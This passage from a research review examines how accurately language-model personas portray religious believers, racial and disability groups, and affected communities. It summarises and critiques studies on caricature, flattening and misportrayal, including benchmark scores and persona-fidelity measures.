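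Some, but not all, newer models do better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 78.5% on the legal questions in *IslamicMMLU*, compared with 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 85.9% for GPT-5.2 and 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are not comparable with those in Atif and colleagues' study, because choosing the right ruling from four options is easier than stating it without being given options. Even so, a recurring mistake was choosing a ruling from a different school than the one named in the question.

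Abdelaal and colleagues also looked for default preferences, using 800 questions whose four options each gave a different school's correct ruling. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. That can't be right if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, because 35.6% would be too far above 25% to be chance. When a persona prompt names no school, the model's answers could easily reflect such a preference.

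*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) added three Shi'i schools and drew 718 test items from 38 legal texts spanning 1,200 years. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-5, got 67.65% right. Some questions contained a false premise. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, said a particular sales contract must state. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises. Accepting them is a serious fault in a persona, because a user could lead it to defend a ruling that its school doesn't hold.

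The overall score is harder to interpret because some questions ask what a particular book says on a particular page, and a competent Hanafi jurist might get some of those wrong too. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the models' overall scores by at most about four points, up or down.

A faithful jurist should also know when not to answer. Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. They told models to admit ignorance at the slightest doubt or "go to jail". On a sample of 48 Arabic questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash then declined to answer 90% of the time and got about 1% wrong, while GPT-4o never declined on the English versions and got about 45% wrong.

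A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo reviewed 213 of the legal questions in *IslamicMMLU*, and two experts in Islamic law graded 140 answers for *IslamicLegalBench*. None of the three studies asked ordinary Muslims whether the answers represented them. That is reasonable for a test of legal knowledge, but it means high scores are not evidence that a model can portray a typical Muslim in Jakarta or Cairo.

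### Personas of ordinary believers

Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, compared personas' answers with believers' own survey answers. They selected 384 World Values Survey respondents from each of eight religious groups and gave small Llama and Mistral models each person's characteristics, including religion and country. The models then predicted the person's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions.

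| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Roman Catholic | 66.0% |
| Non-religious | 65.2% |
| Evangelical | 64.7% |
| Eastern Orthodox | 63.2% |
| Protestant | 62.2% |
| Hindu | 61.0% |
| Buddhist | 56.0% |
| Muslim | 55.1% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so the Muslim and Buddhist personas were barely informative. But religion may not be the cause. When Sinacola and colleagues grouped people by region instead, accuracy was 67.6% for Europe and 54.0% for the Middle East, so the models may be worse at predicting people from the countries where most Muslims live. A group whose members mostly agree is also easier to predict, and the study has no baseline for that. Stronger models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 71% on a general sample, but the researchers didn't test them by religion.

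Other evidence suggests that religion is difficult for models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that models performed worst on religious and ideological groups, and simulated philosophers made their largest errors on the philosophy of religion.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on how believers respond to testimony. The models played personas built from the profiles of real participants in an earlier experiment, all of whom held some religious or scientific belief without knowing the mechanism behind it. Each persona rated its confidence in the belief from 1 to 7. The prompt then described a trusted expert who shared the belief but said of its mechanism either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery", and the persona rated its confidence again.

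The personas' initial confidence in religious beliefs was close to that of the real believers, averaging between 5.08 and 5.49, depending on the model, compared with 5.39 for people. Without a persona, the same models averaged 2.10 to 3.38. The profiles included people's answers to questions about their attitudes, which probably made the starting level easier to match.

The personas matched people less well in their reactions to "It's a mystery". People's confidence in their religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points, but the personas' averages changed by −0.25 to +0.09. For scientific beliefs, people's confidence fell by 1.13 points and the personas' by 1.01 to 1.58. Real people tolerate mystery better in religion than in science, but the personas exaggerated this difference, which makes the result a caricature. It also fits the familiar stereotype of a believer who is completely untroubled by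 mystery.

Another of Guan's experiments had a similar result. People from 24 countries had rated vague New Age statements 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when they came from a physicist than when they came from a spiritual leader. Personas based on 301 of these people either rated the two sources about equally or rated the spiritual leader higher. Guan doesn't break down the results by denomination, so they can't show whether a model plays Catholics better than Hindus.

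### What models do without a persona

Two studies from May 2026 examined how models treat religion by default. Both come from a consortium that includes Brigham Young University, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva University. Neither study gave the model a persona, so they are only indirect evidence about personas. They describe the default behavior that a persona prompt may have to overcome.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models encourage conversion from one religion to another as much as the reverse. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn toward another and wanted the model's thoughts. The 14 options, which included several denominations as well as atheism and agnosticism, gave 182 ordered pairs. GPT-5.4 rated the replies of 20 models from 1 (strongly discouraging)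 to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings of a small sample agreed well with those of six people.

On average, the models favored Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, meaning they encouraged people to join these religions more than to leave them. They most disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models favored Catholicism and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, but they disagreed about many other religions. For example, Grok 4.20 strongly disfavored Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favored it.

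The paper gives the size of these preferences relative to Catholicism:

| | Odds of encouraging joining | Odds of encouraging leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 67% lower | 58% higher |
| Atheism | 17% lower | 103% higher |

These figures are changes in odds, although the paper describes them as how much more or less "likely" encouragement was. Changes in odds are easy to mistake for changes in probability. If a model encouraged 40% of people to leave one religion, doubling the odds would raise that share to about 57%, not 80%.

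These preferences may not be prejudice. When a Protestant considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 warned about shunning and pressure to conform, which some members do face. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether such warnings are appropriate. A model given a Jehovah's Witness persona might describe the faith as an outsider would, as a risk to weigh, when most members presumably experience it differently. This study doesn't show whether that happens.

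Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as honesty, marriage and grief. None of the questions mentioned religion. According to a judge model, about 8% of the answers referred to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader.

The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each read ten questions from a pool of 343 and rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion if the question came up between two ordinary people. The average rating was around 3 ("maybe") on a five-point scale. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.257) with how much religion the models' answers contained.

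The 8% figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers. The judge may also have been too strict. It scored one published GPT-5.4 answer as containing no religion, even though the answer suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". And people who expect religion to come up between two people may not want a chatbot to raise it.

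The paper's claim that models mention religion more often for abstract questions than for practical ones is unreliable. The paper lists grief among the topics with the most mentions of religion in one place and among those with the fewest in another.

Models' default answers are not consistently for or against religion. The models in Guan's study assigned little confidence to religious beliefs when they answered as themselves, and those in Wingate and colleagues' study rarely mentioned religion, yet those in the conversion study encouraged people to leave atheism more than to adopt it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an older study, compared models' opinions with those of American religious groups and found only small differences in how closely they matched each group. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, long since superseded, was closest to agnostics (0.716 on the study's measure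 of similarity) and furthest from Orthodox Christians (0.692).

A Muslim or Catholic persona might therefore give purely secular advice about grief unless the question mentions faith. Researchers could test this by asking assigned personas and members of each religion the same everyday questions, then comparing how often and in what way each group mentions prayer, scripture or clergy.

### Scripture and commentary as a source

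Giving a religious persona the tradition's texts can make it more accurate. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. *IslamicMMLU* includes a rough test of this, because it evaluates both Fanar, an Arabic-focused model from Qatar, and Fanar-Sadiq, a version with a retrieval system for Islamic sources.

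| Subject | Fanar | Fanar-Sadiq |
|---|---|---|
| Quran | 56.9% | 94.4% |
| Hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds) | 66.5% | 72.9% |
| Islamic law | 74.5% | 77.4% |

The Quran questions are about things like the text of a numbered verse, which a search can find directly. Scores on the law questions rose by only three points, perhaps because the model must still work out which school a retrieved passage belongs to and how it applies. The two systems may also differ in other ways, so retrieval might not explain the whole gain.

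The case for grounding a persona in texts is still strong. Many believers want a representative of their religion to state its teaching correctly, even where they disagree with it. Texts also make a persona easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a claimed ruling with its source. And good commentaries record disagreements that a model might otherwise leave out, as the Kuwaiti encyclopedia does for the four Sunni schools.

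However, this approach represents the tradition's texts rather than its people, and the texts only partly represent even its scholars. Abdelaal and colleagues took their legal questions from a single encyclopedia, which they acknowledge leaves out minority opinions within schools, regional variations and contemporary legal reasoning. Atif and colleagues distinguish a school's established rulings from fatwas, which a scholar adapts to the circumstances of the person asking. A persona that recites the established ruling may therefore give that person a different answer than a living jurist would.

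The right source for a persona depends on its role. The Catholic bioethicist in ADEPT's ventilator debate should rely on Church documents, because its job is to argue from Church teaching. A persona of a Catholic patient who might need the ventilator should draw on what Catholic patients believe and want. More Church documents could make that persona less accurate. For example, a persona that recited the doctrine of the Eucharist would differ from most of the American Catholics in Pew's survey.

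## Do personas of social groups exaggerate or erase variety?

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told GPT-4 to speak as an American with impaired vision and asked for its thoughts on immigration. In one reply, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of the crowds at the border.

That reply may contain three errors. It probably exaggerates how much eyesight affects views on immigration, which makes it a caricature. It may sound more like a sighted person imagining blindness than like a blind person, which is misportrayal. And if most of the persona's replies focus on eyesight, they leave out the range of opinions among people with impaired vision, which is flattening.

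The same persona answers can both caricature groups, by exaggerating the differences between them, and flatten them, by reducing the variety within each. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which three groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10. The people's averages are 4, 5 and 6, with a standard deviation of 1.3 within each group. The personas' averages are 3.34, 5 and 6.66, with standard deviations of 0.81, 0.44 and 0.81. When the three groups are pooled, the personas' answers have the same distribution as the people's.

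The total variance is the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within the groups:

- people: 0.67 + 1.69 = 2.36
- personas: 1.84 + 0.50 = 2.34

The two totals differ only because of rounding, so a researcher who checked only the pooled results would notice nothing wrong. But group membership accounts for 28% of the variation among the people and 79% among the personas. Whenever personas match people's overall spread but exaggerate the differences between groups, they lose variety within them.

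### Measuring caricature without human data

CoMPosT is an early method for detecting caricature in free text, named after the context, model, persona and topic that define a simulation. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) applied the method to GPT-4 in three steps.

1. Generate three sets of 100 texts. In the first, a persona comments on a topic, such as a nonbinary person posting about computers in an online forum. The second set keeps the topic but replaces the persona with "a person". The third keeps the persona but gives no topic.
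2. Train a classifier to tell the first set from the second, and test it on texts it has not seen. If its accuracy is no better than chance, the persona made no detectable difference and can't be a caricature.
3. Find the words that best distinguish the second set from the third. These words define a line that runs from the topic at one end to the persona at the other. Then measure where the first set falls on the line.

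The final score is (*s* − *t*)/(*p* − *t*), where *s*, *t* and *p* are the average positions of the first, second and third sets. If the neutral person's texts are at −0.2, the topic-free persona's at 0.3 and the texts under test at 0.1, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0 means that the persona wrote about the topic much as the neutral person did, and a score of 1 means that it wrote much as it does when given no topic.

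Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, including the neutral one, on 30 pairs of forum topics, each with a general and a specific version. The classifier could identify every persona. Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the five highest caricature scores, and men and women had some of the lowest. In interviews based on survey questions, the only change in the top five was that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona.

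General, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced the most caricature, and the score fell as topics became more specific. This is probably because "health" gives a model little to write about, so it uses the only other detail in the prompt, the persona. When the topic was computers and electronics, the neutral persona wrote about computers, while the nonbinary persona wrote about identity and LGBTQ+ activism.

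CoMPosT needs no human data, which is convenient but is also its main weakness. The far end of the line is the model's own picture of the group, so a high score shows that the persona drifted toward that picture. But real nonbinary people might also bring up their identity in some of these discussions. A persona can also be stereotyped and still score low. Given no topic, GPT-4's female persona praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet women had low caricature scores. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such stereotypes.

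### Personas beside human self-descriptions

Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, added the missing comparison with real people. They asked 126 Americans six open questions on topics such as their average day, values and skills. In 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions while playing personas with the participants' demographic details. Each model played four versions of each participant, from race alone to a full profile that also included age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

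The researchers then looked for words that set each group's texts apart from those of White personas or White participants. The table lists some of the top ten.

| Group | Typical of personas | Typical of people |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, parents, kimchi | learning, math, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | technical, science, god, design |
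| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, traditions, elders, wisdom | business, festival, native, learn |

The personas' words are nearly all about ethnicity, while the human participants' words are mostly about work, study and hobbies. Racially coded words remained prominent in the personas even when the prompt gave a full profile. "Math" and "anime" on the participants' list also fit stereotypes, but with only 26 Asian participants, one or two enthusiasts could have put a word on the list.

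Part of this contrast comes from the instructions. The prompt assigned the model a race, while the survey's introduction asked people to describe themselves and didn't mention race. Someone asked to describe herself "as a Black woman" would probably say more about being Black than someone asked about her average day. A fairer test would give the model and the survey participants the same cue.

The comparison of variety within groups is more convincing. Venkit and colleagues measured how much the texts in each group differed from one another in meaning. These are the scores for personas defined only by race:

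| Group | Personas | People | Personas' variety as a share of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 88% |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 74% |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 60% |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 60% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 | 58% |

Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because personas of the same race had identical prompts while the real people differed in age, job and many other ways. But this applies equally to the White personas, which lost far less variety than the minority personas.

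Venkit and colleagues also report that the models made racial groups too different from one another, but the "novelty" score they cite doesn't measure differences between groups. It compares the variety within one group with the variety in the whole collection, so a group with unusually uniform texts scores high even if its texts resemble everybody else's. The scores rank the five groups of personas in exactly the reverse order of the variety within them.

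Other figures in the study do suggest exaggeration. The race-only personas had a combined variety score of 1.621, well above the score within any of the four minority groups. That would happen if texts from different groups differed more than texts from the same group. Among people, the combined score was 1.910, about the same as within each group, so a person's race was a poor guide to what they would write.

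### Members, outsiders and models

Unlike the other two studies, the one by Wang and colleagues surveyed outsiders, so it can show whether a persona sounds like an outsider. It covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 members and 100 outsiders, or 3,200 people in total. Members answered for themselves, and outsiders answered about the group or as if they belonged to it. In the summer of 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B each produced 100 answers per identity.

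The study used nine questions. One was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about political issues on which survey answers vary with identity, such as immigration and gun regulation for the gender groups. Three were judgment tasks, such as deciding whether a message is offensive, and were given only to the race and gender groups. The last three tested how wide a range of ideas a model could produce, without comparing it with people.

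To detect misportrayal, the researchers first removed phrases such as "as a woman". For each model answer, they then found the closest answer from a group member and the closest from an outsider, and tested which of the two was closer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, based on wording, meaning or a five-point rating of each answer. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per question. For the groups that fared worst, the table shows in how many of these comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' answers.

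| Group | Life in America (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | not reported | 27 |
| Women | not reported | 26 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that White people are on this list because White Americans rarely comment on their own race, so much of what models have read about being White could come from other people. The judgment tasks showed no misportrayal, since identity hardly affected anyone's answers.

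This evidence is weaker than the counts make it seem. The six measures all use the same answers, so the 18 confirmations out of 24 are not independent. Statistical significance also does not measure the size of an effect, and in many cases the members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly. If the two sets of human answers are nearly the same, it matters little which one the model is closer to.

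A more serious problem is that some participants seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers about life in America for four identities and estimated how many a language model had written:

| Identity | Members (of 100) | Outsiders (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary people | 2 | 6 |
| Men | 5 | 0 |
| Millennials | 7 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues left these answers in the data because they had no reliable way to filter them out. A chatbot's answer among the outsiders' answers gives a model an artificially close match, especially when the measure is based on the closest answer. Outsiders apparently used chatbots more than members did for women and non-binary people, who are both among the groups that fared worst, and less than members did for men and Millennials, who are not. Four identities are too few to show that this caused the result, and the check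 didn't cover people with impaired vision. But the misportrayal finding needs to be replicated with fewer chatbot-written answers and current models.

The researchers also tried to reduce misportrayal by giving the persona a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of calling it a Black man. They reasoned that online text more often comes with its author's name than with the author's race. Names usually brought the Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote, though a gap remained, and helped the White personas less. This method can't help with blind or non-binary personas, the two groups that did badly on both kinds of question, because a name doesn't indicate either trait.

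### Lost variety within groups

Wang and colleagues' evidence for flattening is much stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than the group's members on every question and by nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on the rating scale. GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, while participants rated their own, which could explain part of that gap, but the measures based on the text itself also show less variety in the models' answers.

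For example, the models often described being non-binary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected. A real participant wrote that his situation was "a bit complicated" because he identified as transmasculine and used both he/him and they/them.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many distinctive words as people did, but only because it had started to write nonsense. Its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. The researchers also added a reminder that being a Black woman is only one part of the persona's identity. In a small test with a question about vacations, this made little difference to any of the models' answers.

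Demographic labels may be unnecessary if the aim is only to collect many different ideas. Personas with random hobbies and pets, Myers-Briggs personality types or astrological signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as personas with a race, gender or disability. The random personas' scores for variety are somewhat inflated because their answers kept mentioning the assigned details. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) found that personas based on values and identity, without demographics, could match or outperform fuller ones and showed less demographic bias.

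Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, examined flattening in much narrower groups. They divided 6,475 respondents to a 2020 American election survey into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, such as Hispanic Catholic men with graduate degrees. For each subgroup, they calculated how likely a model was to choose each answer to two questions, one about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. The table shows the share of subgroups in which a single answer had more than 95% support.

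| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | not reported |

The real gap is probably larger, because the human figures overstate how much people in these groups agree. The average subgroup has only 16 respondents and many must have fewer. In the extreme case, a subgroup of one person is always unanimous.

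Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Llama 405B gave inconsistent answers. Splitting women by religion in a survey can't change what women as a whole think, but including religion in the prompts changed the models' overall answers. Personas defined by sex, race and education mostly said that abortion should always be a woman's choice, as half of the real respondents did. Once the prompts included religion, the most common answer was that abortion should be legal only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, even though about a third of the respondents were atheists, agnostics or "nothing in particular". The models apparently treated any mention of religion as a strong cue about abortion.

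Li and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this inconsistency to get a more varied sample by combining answers from many detailed personas. But the variety is only useful if the personas' views match those of the people they represent. When Li and colleagues built the answers for women from GPT-4's most detailed personas, the match with real women's views on abortion fell from about 0.5 to 0.35.

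Flattening also affects personas based on real individuals. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used the preferences of about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. Two open-weight models played personas based on real reviewers' histories. The personas ranked products fairly accurately, with scores between 0.72 and 0.85. But on a shared map of preferences, they covered only 4.6 to 9.4% of the areas where real users were. Personas within a group were also more alike than matched real users, with a similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68, where 1 means identical. The gap is very large, though some of it could come from the method, because the map used reviews for the people and generated answers for the personas.

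Making a model follow its persona more closely can increase exaggeration. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a personality test while the models played 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. They then compared personas described as high on a trait with those described as low on it. For the models that followed their assigned traits best, the two groups' average scores were 7.7 to 13.7 within-group standard deviations apart.

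Xiao and colleagues contrast this difference with ordinary differences between human groups, which rarely exceed 0.5. That comparison is too harsh because the prompts assigned the trait that the test measured. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4. By that standard, the models still exaggerated the difference by a factor of two to three.

The same personas showed almost no political differences on 131 ethical scenarios. Their assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in their answers. In one example, the most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered on the neutral rating. The study has no human answers to these scenarios, so the true political gap is unknown, but a gap that small would be surprising.

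### Differences between the wrong groups

Personas can also show the right amount of difference between groups and still put the differences in the wrong places. Da Silva and colleagues tested for this with World Values Survey data from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and compared them with personas on happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust. They used three measures:

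- Accuracy: how close the personas' answers are to those of the corresponding group.
- Adaptability: the typical distance between two groups of personas, divided by the typical distance between two groups of people. Below 1, the personas compress group differences, and above 1 they amplify them.
- Structure: whether the pairs of groups that are furthest apart among people are also the furthest apart among personas. A score of 1 is a perfect match in rank order.

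In the invented example with three groups, accuracy is 0.93 whether the personas exaggerate the differences between the groups, give all three groups the same answers, or swap the second group's answers with the third's. Only the other two measures distinguish these cases.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure score was 0.06. Even the accuracy is unimpressive, because giving every group the overall average answer was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 cases. Ahn and colleagues found the same problem with predictions for individuals.

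*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) supports the structural finding on other topics, namely political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. Subgroups that disagreed strongly in real life did not reliably disagree when models played them.

The median of 0.06 is not a good estimate for the best current models, because most of the 164 results come from small or medium-sized open models, many of them with extra training on German or Mexican survey answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, the only recent closed model in the study, did much better on religious attendance, where its combined score of 0.726 implies a structure score of at least 0.45. Its combined scores on the other questions were between 0.27 and 0.42. The survey data are also noisy, with about 39 respondents per group, so even perfect personas would score below 1.

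Models compressed differences between groups more often than they amplified them. Among the 52 results for recent models without extra training, 43 showed smaller differences than the survey did. The other nine showed larger differences, all on religious attendance or trust. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1, so most of the results that exaggerated differences also placed them between the wrong groups.

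How researchers measure a model's answers affects this result. They can have the model write an answer, or they can look up the probability it gives to each option before it writes anything. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for one group and 45% for another, a gap of 10 points. If the model writes its answers at a temperature of 0.7, as in this study, likely answers become likelier and the gap grows to about 14 points. On religious attendance, written answers showed amplification in four of seven cases and probabilities in two of six. But on happiness and political position, both methods showed compression every time, so the choice of method can't explain the overall pattern.

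These results seem to conflict with the caricatures that Cheng and Venkit found, perhaps because the questions differed. An open request for a self-description lets a model express an identity in many ways, while a question about happiness has no answer obviously associated with being Mexican or widowed. Models seem to exaggerate when a label and a topic have a familiar association, such as religion and abortion or ancient philosophy and Aristotle, and otherwise tend to give every group much the same answer.

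### Are models worse than human outsiders?

People also stereotype groups they don't belong to. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have little personal experience with. Venkit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee, Montgomery and Lai, which found that language models portray socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones, a bias also known in people. If a hospital would otherwise have a sighted employee guess what blind patients want, a language model playing a blind patient might be no worse.

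Wang and colleagues' main test can't show whether a model or an outsider portrays a group more accurately, because it only measures whether the model's answers are closer to those of outsiders or members. Suppose members of a group rate the difficulty of their lives at 3 on average, outsiders imitating them say 4, and a model says 3.6. The test counts this as misportrayal because the model is 0.4 points from the outsiders and 0.6 from the members. But the model is still more accurate than the outsiders, who are a full point from the members.

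Their appendix has more direct evidence on exaggeration. It compares how far apart different identities' answers are, and the models made the identities differ more than human outsiders did when imitating them. That suggests the 2023 models exaggerated the differences between groups more than people did. The comparison doesn't show whether outsiders also erase less of the variety within each group, because the published comparison of variety covers only group members and models.

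A decisive test would put the same questions, with the same mention of identity, to members, outsiders and a current model. It would then compare the outsiders and the model with the members on how close their answers are, how far apart they place different groups, and how much variety they show within each group. A second sample of members would show how close a match is possible. The researchers would also need to ensure that no participant used a chatbot, perhaps by interviewing them in person. Wang and colleagues have already collected most of the human answers this test needs, but their consent terms prevent them from releasing the data.

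The result would matter most to someone choosing between a persona and an uninformed colleague, and much less to a researcher who wants to replace a survey of blind people. The researcher would need the persona's answers to match what blind people say, regardless of how badly sighted people guess.

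## Can a persona speak for an affected community?

A landlord who plans to demolish an apartment block may consult the tenants, partly because they know things like which elevator keeps breaking down and who looks after whose children. The tenants also have something to lose, and they can object to the plan, to the landlord's questions and to how the landlord describes them. If the landlord consults personas instead, they need to be accurate, as they would in survey research, but the landlord also has to explain what happens to the tenants' objections.

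Researchers seldom build personas of affected communities. Of the 63 studies reviewed by Batzner and colleagues, 43% targeted a general population. Only three targeted a healthcare population, such as people with diabetes, and five mentioned disability among their personas' attributes. These counts don't show whether members of those groups checked the personas.

Even in the studies that do make a comparison, the judges usually come from outside the community.

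### Interviewing a simulated participant

In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 American researchers to repeat one of their own interview studies with a persona. The original participants included gig workers, older adults and deaf people. Each researcher described a participant to GPT-4-turbo, interviewed the persona for 30 to 45 minutes and compared its answers with a transcript of a real interview. Together, the researchers wrote 44 persona prompts and asked 179 questions.

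Most of the researchers were skeptical beforehand, and the overlap surprised them. One, whom the paper calls Henri, got complaints about senior care homes that closely matched what older adults had told him, especially about having no control over routines and activities.

The differences emerged as the interviews went on. Drivers for ride-sharing apps had told Daria about particular incidents, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, while the personas raised only general concerns. Elliot, who studies software that manages workers, noticed that his simulated worker praised benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. The occupational therapists Henri had interviewed told him at first that they try not to separate people with dementia from everyone else, but on the fourth day they admitted that they often have to. He thought a model would give only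 the first, by-the-book answer.

The personas also rarely challenged the interviewer's premises unless the prompt asked them to, so a consultation like this can't show the organizer that they have asked the wrong question. Daria had assumed that the apps told drivers very little, and some real drivers corrected her, saying they got all the information they needed about their work history. The tone of the personas' answers changed when she stopped asking about "transparency concerns" and asked about experiences with information instead.

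These are the impressions of expert researchers who knew which answers came from a machine. Several feared that simulated interviews would devalue their profession. The suggested prompt also asked for detailed answers, which may partly explain why they averaged 357 words. GPT-4-turbo is long out of date. No drivers or care-home residents judged the personas. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study in Bangladesh, used a rating scale instead, and answers written by people scored higher than the personas' answers in every category of religion, gender and politics.

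### Disability and illness

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compares 1,080 social media posts that language models wrote as disabled personas to about 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they had a disability. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, all since superseded. The personas had autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unspecified disability.

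The personas were far more cheerful than the people, but the topics they left out matter more for a consultation. The researchers looked for emotionally charged words that distinguished the two sets of posts. "Job," "pain," "school" and "doctor" were among the most typical of the Reddit users, who also wrote more about money and unemployment. "Community," "inclusion" and "journey" were typical of the personas. Someone who read only the personas' posts might conclude that disabled people mainly want to belong, and fail to ask about their finances.

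Part of this contrast comes from the setting, since the prompts told the models to introduce themselves, while people often turn to a forum because something has gone wrong. A second comparison avoids that problem by using posts the same models wrote as "a person," with no disability mentioned. Careers and entertainment came up disproportionately in those posts. The models therefore linked work with people who aren't disabled, although disabled Reddit users wrote a lot about jobs.

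Better source material can make a persona's facts more accurate but leave its speech unrealistic. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Persona-L, a system that draws on retrieved real-world material about people with Down syndrome, in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*. Ten caregivers and professionals created personas and questioned them. They generally recognized the personas' interests and forms of support, such as visual schedules and checklists, but found the speech too polished, too pleasant and too uniform. One participant said her stepbrother, like the persona, likes to help with cooking but would never put it into words. Another thought the system had "scraped websites that talk about Down syndrome."

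Nobody with Down syndrome judged these personas. Wu and colleagues defend caregivers as reliable informants, particularly for people who can't give feedback themselves. But caregivers have views of their own, and one participant said she never thinks of her brother or her clients with Down syndrome as good advocates for themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a dispute over autism in which autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma, while relatives and caretakers pressed for medical treatment. A persona that caregivers approve of could reflect the caregivers' side in such a dispute.

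A hospital that tests a discharge summary on patients mainly needs to find out what they don't understand. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 people with personas played by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both groups read discharge summaries, answered factual questions, for example about the diagnosis and the treatment, and rated how clear the text was. The personas matched people better on the factual questions than on the ratings. All four models' factual answers were closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people without one. The personas also chose "I don't know" too rarely, and the match was worst for a summary that was short but full of medical terms.

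A hospital that relied on these personas could approve a letter that many patients can't follow, and it would be most likely to misjudge less educated patients. The human answers are an imperfect standard, though, because they came from online participants who imagined being patients, and only one participant was 65 or older.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a similar problem with simulated patients who asked a chatbot for medical advice. On average, the simulated patients did better than real participants at identifying the likely condition and deciding what to do. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of 30 sets of ten trials, either all ten simulated patients made the right decision or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

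### Children and older people

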